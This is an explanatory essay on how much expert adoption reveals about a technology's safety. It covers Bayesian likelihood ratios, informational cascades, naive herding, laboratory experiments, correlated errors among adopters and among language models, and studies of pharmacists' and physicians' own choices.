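# What widespread adoption by sophisticated users reveals about a technology's safety

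## What would make adoption evidence of safety?

People often judge a technology's safety by who uses it. If engineers, doctors or programmers who know a tool well adopt it enthusiastically, an onlooker may conclude that it cannot be very dangerous. Risk assessors, who estimate how likely and how severe a technology's harms are, encounter this argument about building materials, fuels, software and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions as well as answer questions. This inference is sometimes sound and sometimes nearly worthless, and you can't tell which from the number of users alone.

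Adoption here means the decision to use a technology regularly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also treats adoption as a decision, made by a person, team or firm, and distinguishes it from diffusion, the wider social process that raises the level of adoption. Widespread adoption consists of many such decisions, which may or may not be independent. A sophisticated user is someone with above-average skill in using a technology, but that skill doesn't imply knowledge of its hazards. For example, a lorry driver can drive very well without knowing what diesel exhaust does to lungs.

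### The argument at its strongest

Suppose a professional climber is buying a rope. She knows how ropes wear and fail, she is the one who falls if hers breaks, and the shop stocks a dozen others. If she uses the rope hard for several seasons and then buys the same model again, her choice seems to give someone who knows nothing about ropes some evidence that it is safe.

Suppose skilled people with much to lose, who are free to refuse a technology, try it and keep using it. If it had a serious hazard, they would have noticed and stopped, so it probably has none. This argument has force, partly because a climber who uses a rope risks injury if she is wrong about it, whereas praising it carries no such risk. Her choice may also draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. Her feel for a worn sheath, for example, may never reach a safety report, yet it affects which rope she buys. Economists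 call what people learn about a technology for themselves, rather than by watching others, a private signal.

Both of the "would have" steps are claims about how people would behave if the hazard existed. Studying the enthusiasm alone cannot establish them. Probability theory offers a simple way to quantify how much they matter.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event, as Habibzadeh explains in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (2025), are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, which gives odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The rule is then a single multiplication:

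*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the technology is hazardous, divided by how probable it is if the technology is safe. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a hazard, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. When the ratio is near 1, the observation is about equally probable either way, so the observer learns little from it.

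Doctors read test results with the same arithmetic. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives an example in which 20% of patients are sick, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. Adoption is supposed to lower the odds that a technology is dangerous, as a negative result lowers the odds that a patient is sick.

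Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology carries a serious hazard, and then learns that experts have adopted it. Suppose also that experts would adopt it with probability 0.6 if the hazard exists and 0.9 if it does not. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.9, or 0.67. The odds of a hazard fall from 0.25 to 0.167, and its probability falls from 20% to about 14%.

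Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 technologies like this one, 200 have the hazard and 800 do not. Experts adopt 120 of those with the hazard and 720 of those without it. Of the 840 technologies they adopt, 120 have the hazard, which is one in seven.

If the harm is delayed, experts deciding today have almost nothing to go on. They would adopt with probability 0.88 if the hazard exists and 0.9 if it does not. The ratio is 0.98, so the chance of a hazard falls only to about 19.6%. The experts are no less skilled or keen than before, but their adoption is weaker evidence because nearly all of its value as evidence depends on how they would behave if the hazard exists, and they would now probably adopt anyway.

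For a sense of scale, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* lists rough labels that medical researchers use for likelihood ratios. The table below assumes a 20% initial chance of a hazard and a 0.9 chance that experts would adopt a safe technology. It varies only the chance that they would adopt a hazardous one.

| Chance that experts adopt if the hazard exists | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hazard after seeing adoption | Medical label for the change |
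|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 20% | None |
| 0.88 | 0.98 | 19.6% | Minimal decrease |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 14.3% | Minimal decrease |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 7.7% | Small decrease |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 4.0% | Moderate decrease |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.4% | Large and often conclusive decrease |

Even the more favourable of the two worked cases is therefore weak evidence by medical standards. Adoption is strong evidence only if experts would almost never adopt a technology of this kind if it were hazardous, which is a strong assumption to make about any group.

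Refusal can be much more informative than adoption. With the first set of figures, experts decline a hazardous technology with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.1. Refusal is therefore four times as likely when the technology is hazardous, and it would raise the probability of a hazard from 20% to 50%. People who are reassured when experts adopt a technology ought to be correspondingly alarmed when experts decline it, but it is not clear that they usually are.

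The ratio also does not depend on the assessor's initial estimate, so two people who disagree about how likely the hazard is can still agree on how strongly the adoption counts as evidence. The same evidence that moved the first assessor from 20% to 14% would move someone who began at 50% to 40%.

### Five conditions

A hazard makes experts less likely to adopt a technology only if the harm, or some sign of it, appears before they decide, and they recognise it, care about it and are able to decline. Let *d* be the probability that the hazard would deter an expert who would otherwise have adopted. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − *d*. In the first worked case *d* is one third, and in the delayed case it is about one in forty-five.

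*d* is the probability that every link holds, so it is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links holding. If all four are 0.9, *d* is about 0.66 and the 20% chance of a hazard falls to about 8%. If any one of them is 0.05 and the other three stay at 0.9, *d* is below 0.04 and the chance of a hazard falls only to about 19.4%. Three strong links do not make up for a weak fourth, so an assessor does better to look for the weakest link than to add up points in favour. A fifth condition, independence, determines how much evidence each further adopter adds to the first.

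**Adopters can detect the hazard.** A cook notices a loose pan handle the first time she lifts the pan, and she soon stops using it. She cannot smell carbon monoxide from a faulty stove, so her years of using the stove are no evidence that its fumes are safe. People cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. A car owner, for example, often cannot tell after a repair whether it was necessary.

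Adoption is stronger evidence of safety when the adopters bear the harm themselves. A household with a wood-burning stove gets the warmth, but the neighbours get much of the smoke. Harm that falls on people other than the one who chose to use the technology is called external harm. As Helbling explains in *What Are Externalities?* (2010), a polluter weighs its own costs and profits and leaves out the costs to the people it harms. An adopter whose technology mainly harms others could therefore know all about the hazard and adopt anyway.

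**Adopters are free to refuse.** If an office worker files her expenses every month for ten years in software her company chose, her use is mainly evidence about the company's purchasing decision. People can also lack a real choice without being ordered to use something, as when all of a freelancer's clients expect a certain program.

**The harm has had time to appear.** Strong sun can cause sunburn by evening and skin cancer decades later. This delay between exposure and harm is called latency. When it is long, as with asbestos, early adopters choose before the relevant evidence exists. Rare harms also need enough use to appear, whatever their latency. A household that has never had a fire has not learned whether its smoke alarm works in one. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr describes society as having reached acceptable balances of technological benefit and social cost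 through trial, error and later correction. On that account, the technologies in use at any moment include some whose harms have not yet been discovered.

Adoption is better evidence of safety when adopters judge independently. If five friends recommend a restaurant, but all five read the same review and none has eaten there, their recommendations amount to one opinion at most. In the extreme case, called an informational cascade, each person rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own private evidence, so later choices add no information.

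Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each new choice adds independent evidence. The worked example treated the experts' adoption as one observation. If instead each expert's adoption had a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and each expert judged independently, two adopters would lower the 20% to 10% and six would lower it to about 2%. If the other five copied the first, the figure would be 14%, the same as for one adopter.

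*Experts* (Goldman 2001) explains when a second expert's agreement adds evidence, and the same reasoning applies to adoption. When two experts agree, the combined likelihood ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second factor. That factor is the probability that the second expert agrees, given the first's opinion, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

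A second person's adoption would count as evidence if that person might have decided against the technology. Two engineers who test a machine separately could each have rejected it. An engineer who looks for flaws in a colleague's reasons and finds none could also have rejected it, so partial independence is worth something. But Goldman also warns that people who work in the same field very commonly share some third influence, even when neither has influenced the other.

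Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general and faults an assumption in the formal proof. His objection partly applies to adoption. A programmer who copies only colleagues whose past choices turned out well uses some judgment in choosing whom to copy, and an observer can learn from that. But the observer learns mostly about the colleague's reliability, which would rarely be as informative as a second inspection of the tool.

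### Usefulness, private balance and overall safety

The argument from adoption goes wrong most easily when assessors mistake evidence that a technology is useful for evidence that it is safe. Assessors often form a single impression from users' enthusiasm, without separating usefulness, the users' own balance of benefit and risk, and safety for everyone. A gardener who uses a petrol leaf blower every working day finds it useful because it clears a lawn faster than a rake. With ear defenders on, he also finds the benefit worth the noise and fumes. But his choice doesn't show that the blower is safe for everyone, including the people next door, who had no say in it.

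Adoption is best at indicating usefulness, because people seldom keep using a tool that does nothing for them if they are free to drop it. Yet usefulness and hazard can have the same source. A stronger paint stripper works faster and gives off harsher fumes, and decorators who cannot judge the long-term effect of the fumes will prefer it for its speed. The likelihood ratio may then exceed 1, meaning that adoption is more likely if the product is hazardous than if it is safe. If professionals would adopt the hazardous product with probability 0.95 and the safe one with probability 0.9, their adoption slightly raises the chance of a hazard, from 20% to about 21%, whereas adoption would have to lower that chance to be evidence of safety.

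It is harder to infer how individuals weigh risk against benefit. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* points out that anyone can cut the risk of injury by living in a house without stairs or by taking the train. Many people do neither. It argues that people who assess risks accurately will pursue a risky activity until the benefit of a little more of it equals the expected cost of accidents. They may therefore keep using a technology that carries considerable risk, as long as the benefit is large. Choices depend on what people want as well as what they believe, so two people who ride the same model of motorcycle may disagree completely about how dangerous it is.

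Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that regulators should presume in favour of respecting people's choices when those choices are self-regarding, adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. The presumption can give way if the choices would make people's lives go worse. He addresses when to defer to a choice rather than what the choice is evidence of, but his restrictions overlap a good deal with the conditions on detecting and bearing the harm. A choice may also deserve respect when the thing chosen is unsafe, as when a fully informed adult decides to climb a dangerous mountain.

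To judge whether a technology is safe for everyone, an assessor has to add the harm to outsiders to the private balance. Adopters' behaviour reveals little about that harm unless they care about the outsiders or have to compensate them. Helbling notes that when producers count only their own costs and others bear the rest, they make more of a good than is best for society. Heavy use is therefore not even mildly reassuring about harm to outsiders, since an observer should expect enthusiastic uptake when most of the harm falls on other people.

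## How many independent judgments does widespread adoption contain?

A thousand experts who use the same tool may have made a thousand independent judgments about it or only one or two, and adoption looks the same from outside either way. Herd behaviour is convergence on the same choice for any reason, including fashion, pressure and shared marketing. Economists have paid special attention to one cause that can affect even people who reason well and want only to choose correctly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that such people can leave almost everything they collectively know unused.

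### A cascade, move by move

The version below follows the layout in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that grew out of those two papers. Laboratory managers decide one after another whether to adopt a new centrifuge. Before any tests, it is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each manager runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. She can see what earlier managers chose, but not their test results. She adopts if, on this evidence, the machine is more likely to be sound than flawed, and follows her own test if the odds are even.

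Ann decides first and has only her own test to go on. If the result is favourable, the odds that the machine is sound are 7 to 3, and she adopts it. Anyone watching can work out from her decision what her test showed.

Bob sees Ann adopt. If his test is also favourable, the two results together give odds of 49 to 9, and he adopts. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's and the odds are even again, so he follows his own test and declines. Either way, his choice reveals his result.

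Suppose Bob adopted. Carol now knows of two favourable tests. If her own is unfavourable, it cancels one of them, leaving odds of 7 to 3 that the machine is sound, so she adopts. She also adopts if her own is favourable. Nobody watching can tell which result she got, so her adoption adds no information, and Dan, who is next, faces the same choice she did. He adopts too, and so does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, and it began even though everyone acted reasonably.

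Had Ann and Bob disagreed, their tests would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh. A cascade therefore starts once one option has a net lead of two choices. In any pair of managers who start level, both tests are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they disagree with probability 0.42. A disagreement only restarts the process, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.09 divided by 0.58, or about 15.5%. For tests of accuracy *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is:

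*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

On average, only about three and a half managers act on their own tests before the cascade begins, and the group learns nothing from any later test results.

By the same calculation, an onlooker should put the odds at 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%, whether there have been two adoptions, ten or ten thousand. Ten independent favourable tests would justify odds of about 4,800 to 1, so an onlooker who mistakes ten adopters for ten such tests overstates the odds by a factor of nearly 900.

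These exact figures depend on the rule for ties. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when the odds are even. Bob might then have adopted only because of the coin toss, and by their formula about 25% of cascades are wrong when tests are 70% accurate.

The order in which people happen to choose can matter more than the evidence they hold. Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's information cancels the first's, so she falls back on general opinion and also picks A. Everyone after her is in the same position, so all 100 eat at A, although their pooled information would have made it practically certain that B was better.

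### Crowds that rest on one test, or none

A cascade can rest on just one test. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's test is right 71% of the time, while the others' tests are still right 70% of the time. Bob then does better to follow her even when his own test disagrees, and so does everyone else. All their choices depend on Ann's test and are wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as in the two-test cascade. If she had gone second, no cascade would have started immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy in their survey. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. In markets, well-informed people tend to act first, since they have the least to gain by waiting to see what others do. If a respected engineer adopts a tool early and conspicuously, the adoptions that follow are weaker evidence than if she had kept quiet.

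Testing also takes time and money. Bob has no reason to spend even a little of either, because whatever the result, he would expect to do at least as well by copying Ann. Nobody after him has a reason to test either. So a thousand managers can own the centrifuge even though only one of them has tested it.

Widespread adoption may not even reflect anyone's test results. The worked examples in the previous section began with a 20% chance of a hazard, or odds of 4 to 1 that the technology is safe. With those odds, an unfavourable result from a test that is right 70% of the time still leaves Ann with odds of 12 to 7 in favour of safety. She and everyone after her adopt whatever their tests show, so the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1. This assumes that wrongly adopting is no worse than wrongly declining. If a manager feared the hazard more and wanted odds of at least 3 to 1 before adopting,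 her choice would depend on her test and would therefore be informative. So the adoption of something that most people already presume safe may contain very little independent judgment, though it contains more when adopters are wary.

A low price can have the same effect as a favourable presumption. In one model in the survey, when buyers' private information is weak, a monopolist earns the most by setting the price just low enough that even buyers with bad news about the product will buy it. Everyone then buys, so nobody can infer the product's quality from the sales figures. Free trials and free software presumably work similarly, though the model does not cover them.

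Onlookers also tend to see who adopts a technology but not who refuses it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that anyone can find out how many Teslas have been sold, but not how many people considered one and decided against it. They describe a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people know how many others have already adopted a product, but not their own place in the queue. In a large population, an adoption cascade then becomes almost certain whether the product is good or bad. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a refusal can be much more informative than an adoption, and an observer who looks only at user numbers misses the refusals.

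Use of a technology can rise rapidly even if few people have investigated it. If people can choose when to act, and only they know how good their own information is, each has a reason to wait for someone better informed. In a model by Zhang, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts and then follows immediately, so the boom reflects only that person's information.

### What breaks a cascade

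A crowd's decision to adopt is easy to overturn when it rests on a net lead of two favourable tests. Any manager whose own test is more than 84.5% accurate will trust it over the crowd. If a manager with a 90% accurate test gets an unfavourable result, the odds shift from 49:9 in favour to about 5:3 against, and she declines. Later managers who know how accurate her test is will take her refusal into account.

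Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, worked out when this kind of correction is certain to happen. If there is no upper limit on how strong a private signal can be, someone will eventually receive one strong enough to overturn a mistaken crowd, and people settle on the right choice in the long run. If there is a limit, they may settle on the wrong one permanently. Even without a limit, correction may take a very long time, because people with extremely strong evidence can be extremely rare. According to the survey, no amount of data could distinguish a world with a few such people from a world with none. Smith and Sørensen also found that when people want different things, choices can stay permanently split between two options. Each group continues to use its own information, but nobody learns anything more from the record of past choices. That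 could easily happen with a tool that some people buy for speed and others for reliability.

Published outcomes can break a cascade even when they carry little information. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of a small chance, before each decision, that somebody publishes a result no more accurate than one person's private test. If each test is right 75% of the time and people toss a coin when the evidence is tied, 81% of cascades are correct by the thousandth person when nobody publishes. One published result per thousand people, on average, raises that to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

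A weak result published before anyone has decided can do harm, though, because it may set off a cascade at once and prevent the early testers from revealing what they know. Once a cascade has begun, a published result can only help. Published outcomes also cover only what people have tried, so even if everyone can see how every choice turned out, a group may settle on a decent option and never discover that a neglected one was better.

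Tonsillectomy may be an example of a cascade among experts that lasted for decades. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, and some of the children died. According to the sources that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, most of the operations were unnecessary and no controlled studies supported the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Local cascades would produce this kind of variation, but so would a few influential teachers with many students each, and we can't tell the two apart from the regional figures.

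The third remedy is to have some people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. If eleven managers test the centrifuge in isolation, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, roughly half as often as the cascade, and an observer can see how lopsided the vote was. Banerjee showed that a group might agree in advance to keep its first few members from seeing one another's choices. The survey calls such people "sacrificial lambs" because they give up information that would have helped them, which makes their choices better evidence for everyone else. For the same reason, the 1992 paper suggests that a patient seeking a second opinion should perhaps not tell the second doctor what the first one said.

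A risk assessor can look for adopters who chose independently. Ten laboratories that chose the same centrifuge before any of them knew about the others are much stronger evidence of its safety than the several hundred that bought it later.

### Imitators who miss the repetition

Everyone in the model so far understands that Carol's adoption adds no information, but real people may not. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies imitators who treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own information. When 100 people in turn choose restaurant A, a fully rational observer infers two favourable signals, while a naive one infers 100. The naive observer's confidence therefore rises past 84.5% and approaches certainty as more people choose A.

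To isolate the effect of this mistake, they chose a setting in which rational people always reach the truth. Each person's action shows exactly how confident she is, so a rational newcomer only needs to combine her own signal with the action of the person just before her. A naive newcomer adds up all the earlier actions, even though each later one already includes the earlier signals. The third person counts the first signal twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the count keeps doubling, so the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first few signals mislead, later evidence may never correct the crowd, however much of it there is. In simulations of their main example, 11% of naive crowds ended up fully confident in the wrong answer.

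A rational crowd that is 99% confident is right 99% of the time, so it can't be both very confident and often wrong. Watching others never makes a rational person worse off on average, because she can always ignore what she sees, but it can leave a naive person worse off than relying on her own experience would. Firm and unanimous confidence among adopters would therefore be good evidence if they were rational, but naive imitators would also become this confident from almost no information.

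Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, apply the idea to medicine. In their model, doctors see how their own patients fare and what earlier doctors prescribed, but not how those doctors' patients fared. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one cures 10%. Suppose one doctor has an early success with a bad drug and keeps using it. In one version of the model, an average of 63 doctors try the drug before the profession rejects it, and 31 of them accept it. A rational doctor who knows of one initial user and 31 followers should still give up the drug after only six failures in a row, because the followers were only imitating. Few doctors would discount their colleagues' choices that heavily, and Eyster and Rabin expect real people to make this mistake. Their historical case is mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the sixteenth century to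 the early twentieth, although they admit that it is still hard to establish whether it did more harm than good.

Their general rule is that a rational observer should imitate several people who drew on a common source as if they were one person. Sometimes she should even give negative weight to some of the people she observes. If two colleagues both copied a third, taking all three choices at face value counts the third person's information three times, so she has to subtract the excess.

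### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) reports the classic experiment. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants then took turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting the ball back, and publicly guessing which urn it was. A correct guess earned two dollars. One draw points to the right urn two thirds of the time, so after two matching guesses, the next participant is more likely to be right by following them, even against their own ball. In the symmetric version of the game, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough for a cascade to start. Cascades therefore occur among people with no wish to conform, but not every time the theory predicts them.

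*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 such experiments. Given how everyone actually behaved, participants would sometimes have earned more by contradicting their own signal, but in most of those cases they followed it. The average participant contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

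In the centrifuge example, if Carol's test is unfavourable, the odds that it is wrong are 7 to 3, just above that threshold. In the urn game, they are exactly 2 to 1. Real cascades should therefore start later than the model predicts, and early adopters' choices should contain more private information. Participants lose money by sticking to their own information, but observers can learn more from their choices.

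*An Experiment On Social Mislearning* (2018) tested for the mistake that Eyster and Rabin describe. Each participant received a private number, saw everyone's earlier entries, and had to estimate the total of all the numbers so far. The correct method is to add your own number to the last entry. The paper reports that 75% of participants did this. The other 25% failed to allow for the repetition of earlier numbers in later entries, which led to excessive imitation and mild losses. The task was about as easy as such a problem gets, because participants went one at a time and could see the whole record. Adopters of a real technology seldom know who copied whom, so more than a quarter of them may well make the mistake.

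This result is compatible with Weizsäcker's, because people can give too much weight to their own evidence relative to other people's and still count some of other people's evidence several times. Eyster and Rabin argue that double counting matters more than the other error to what a crowd ends up believing, since it determines whether a few early signals outweigh the rest.

Most participants in this research were students, but Alevy, Haigh and List tested a more sophisticated group, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, in *Information Cascades: Evidence from a Field Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (2007). They had the professionals and a comparison group of students play the urn game, and analysed more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals judged the quality of the public information better than the students did, and fewer of them ended up in wrong cascades. Some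 still did, and the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites the experiment as evidence that professionals tend to follow other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

The result gives some support to the view that a crowd of experts contains more judgment than a crowd of novices, but it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily. Judging how informative a public signal is is close to what traders do for a living, and all the players knew exactly how reliable a single draw was. A programmer or surgeon who watches colleagues take up a new tool doesn't know exactly how reliable each colleague's evidence is.

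### Agreement without copying

The best-known study of experts adopting something new outside the laboratory concerns the antibiotic tetracycline. In the 1950s the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel asked doctors in four Midwestern cities which colleagues they went to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. They used pharmacies' prescription records to estimate when each of 125 doctors had first prescribed the drug. Doctors with many ties to colleagues adopted it earlier, and the sociologists concluded that it had spread through those ties. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of influence among professionals.

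In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data and added figures on how heavily manufacturers had advertised tetracycline. Once they allowed for marketing, the apparent effect of colleagues disappeared. They also argued that there had been little reason to expect such an effect, given what the medical community already understood about the drug when it came out.

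The reanalysis shows that a cascade can't safely be inferred from the shape of an adoption curve, but it doesn't show that the doctors decided independently. If the same advertisements reached all of them, their decisions shared a source even if no doctor copied another. In that case, an assessor who treated the doctors' judgments as independent because none of them reported following a colleague would overcount the independent judgments.

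Clemen and Winkler provided a way to measure that loss in 1985, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. If each estimate has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

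σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments, which is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the whole group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. The table shows how quickly it gets there.

| Adopters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
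|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If adopters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call low, a thousand adopters count as about five independent judgments. The first ten count as 3.6, so the other 990 together add less than one and a half. Ten adopters whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 provide more independent judgments than a million at a correlation of 0.2. Once there are a few dozen adopters, an assessor learns much more by finding out what they had in common than by counting more of them.

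The formula is about errors, and agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated. Competent chemists agree about the boiling point of water because they all have it right. Errors are correlated when something misleads many people at once, such as a shared textbook, a vendor's benchmark, or a hazard that the standard test can't detect. Nobody has measured ρ for the adopters of most technologies, so the figures in the table are better for showing how quickly the number of adopters stops mattering than for working out a particular case.

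The formula treats everyone in a group alike, whereas Goldman's argument in the previous section concerns a single further expert, whose agreement adds nothing if it was equally likely whether the claim was true or false. In the cascade model, after Ann adopts, Bob adopts with probability 0.7 if the centrifuge is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed, so his adoption multiplies the odds that it is sound by 7/3. Carol then adopts with probability 1 in both cases, so her adoption leaves the odds unchanged.

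Lackey replied in 2013, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, that a person who relies on someone else does not necessarily just repeat what they say. If she keeps checking whether the source is reliable and is ready to disagree, her agreement can still provide some evidence.

Suppose everyone knows that Ann and Bob have the usual 70% tests, but that each manager after them has a 10% chance of having a 90% test instead. After two adoptions, Carol will decline only if she has the better test and it is unfavourable. That happens 1% of the time if the machine is sound and 9% of the time if it is flawed, so her adoption multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Lackey is right that her adoption counts, but it counts for much less than Bob's. Six such followers raise the odds from 5.4 to 1 to just over 9 to 1. At that point even an unfavourable 90% test can't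 change anyone's mind, so Goldman's verdict applies to every later adopter.

### When everyone asks the same AI

People who would once have asked different colleagues about a new tool can now all ask the same AI system. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, adds this possibility to the cascade model. Some people share a single AI signal, and the rest each have an independent one. Observers see the choices but can't tell who used the AI. The shared signal makes long runs of identical choices more likely, but sensible observers know this and give such runs less weight.

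The balance between the two depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is less accurate than people's own signals, its users soon start following the crowd, and nobody finds out what the AI's signal was. Wrong cascades are then more common than in the ordinary model if more than half of the population uses the AI. If the AI is much more accurate than individuals, a user whose AI signal contradicts the crowd will eventually go against it, which reveals the signal to everyone. When individual signals are 70% accurate, an AI with accuracy above 84.5% determines the outcome by itself, so society is wrong exactly as often as the AI, however many independent people there are.

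Such a crowd can make fewer mistakes than one in an ordinary cascade. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the crowd chooses wrongly in 10% of cases, compared with 15.5% in the ordinary cascade. But the crowd's agreement doesn't show an observer whether the AI was right this time. In the middle range, improving the AI can even increase errors. Wang calculates that when 10% of people use the AI, a slight gain in its accuracy can raise the error rate by three or four percentage points at certain thresholds, and the AI must then improve by another four or five points to make up the loss. These results describe idealised reasoners, and Wang does not test them on real AI users.

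The correlation formula gives a rough idea of the effect on people who don't watch each other. Suppose half of them take the AI's answer, half run their own tests, and both sources are equally accurate. The chance that any two people both relied on the AI is then one in four, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25. The average verdict of a thousand such people has about the same variance as the average of four independent judgments. An assessor would gain a lot by asking which 500 had run their own tests, because she would then have 500 independent judgments.

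Consulting several AI systems may not provide independent judgments, because different models can make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to err together, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A team that asks three leading models whether a piece of software is safe, and gets three matching answers, may therefore have much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

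## Do experts' own choices track hidden hazards?

Even independent judgments are poor evidence of safety if the people making them can't tell a hazardous product from a safe one. Experts may know things the public doesn't, so others might learn from what experts choose for themselves. Several studies have tested this by comparing experts' private choices with those of otherwise similar people.

### What pharmacists buy

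Headache pills allow a clean comparison because a store brand often has the same active ingredient as a famous one. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 on its website for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own tablets at the same strength. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied whether people who know a lot about medicines pay the difference.

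"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" drew on records of more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 American households between 2004 and 2011, and on a survey of many of the same households about their occupations and their knowledge of five well-known painkillers. The average respondent identified the active ingredient 59% of the time, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%. Store brands made up 74% of the headache pills bought by the average household, and 91% of those bought by households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping.

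Pharmacists also differ from other people in income and in where they shop. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared purchases in the same chain, area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other household characteristics. The store-brand share was still 15 percentage points higher when the main shopper was a pharmacist or physician. Nurses bought more store brands than lawyers, although lawyers have more schooling. Free samples and staff discounts can't fully explain the pattern, because it also held for people who no longer worked. Among shoppers who knew every ingredient and thought store brands just as safe, occupation made almost no difference. This suggests that the experts chose differently because of what they knew and believed about the pills.

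This is good evidence that experts' choices can reflect facts that many shoppers don't know, but those facts were hardly hidden. The packet lists the active ingredient, and CVS tells customers to compare its aspirin with Bayer's. Bronnenberg and colleagues also assume, without testing it separately, that the experts judge the two products correctly. In 2006, store-brand acetaminophen (paracetamol) was recalled because some pills could contain metal fragments. A pharmacist who bought a bottle the month before would have known the active ingredient but could hardly have known about the metal.

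The experts' advantage was also mostly confined to their own subject. Chefs chose store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper, but health workers were no more likely than anyone else to do so. Chefs did buy more store-brand headache pills, so some of their skill as shoppers may carry over to other products. Even so, a pharmacist's choices are much better evidence about painkillers than about salt.

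### Doctors as patients

Knowledge seems to make less difference when the choice is more complicated than picking a bottle off a shelf. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) compared physicians treated in the American military's health system with similar patients who were not physicians. The physicians followed guidelines on useful and useless treatments only slightly more closely, and not in every case. This suggests that ignorance is not the main reason why patients miss useful treatment and accept useless treatment.

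When a physician is a patient, her care depends partly on what her own doctor recommends, and illness may make even her inclined to go along with it. Her treatment therefore reflects her own knowledge imperfectly. If a cardiologist has a certain scan, that is some evidence that the scan is worth having, but weaker evidence than her expertise would suggest.

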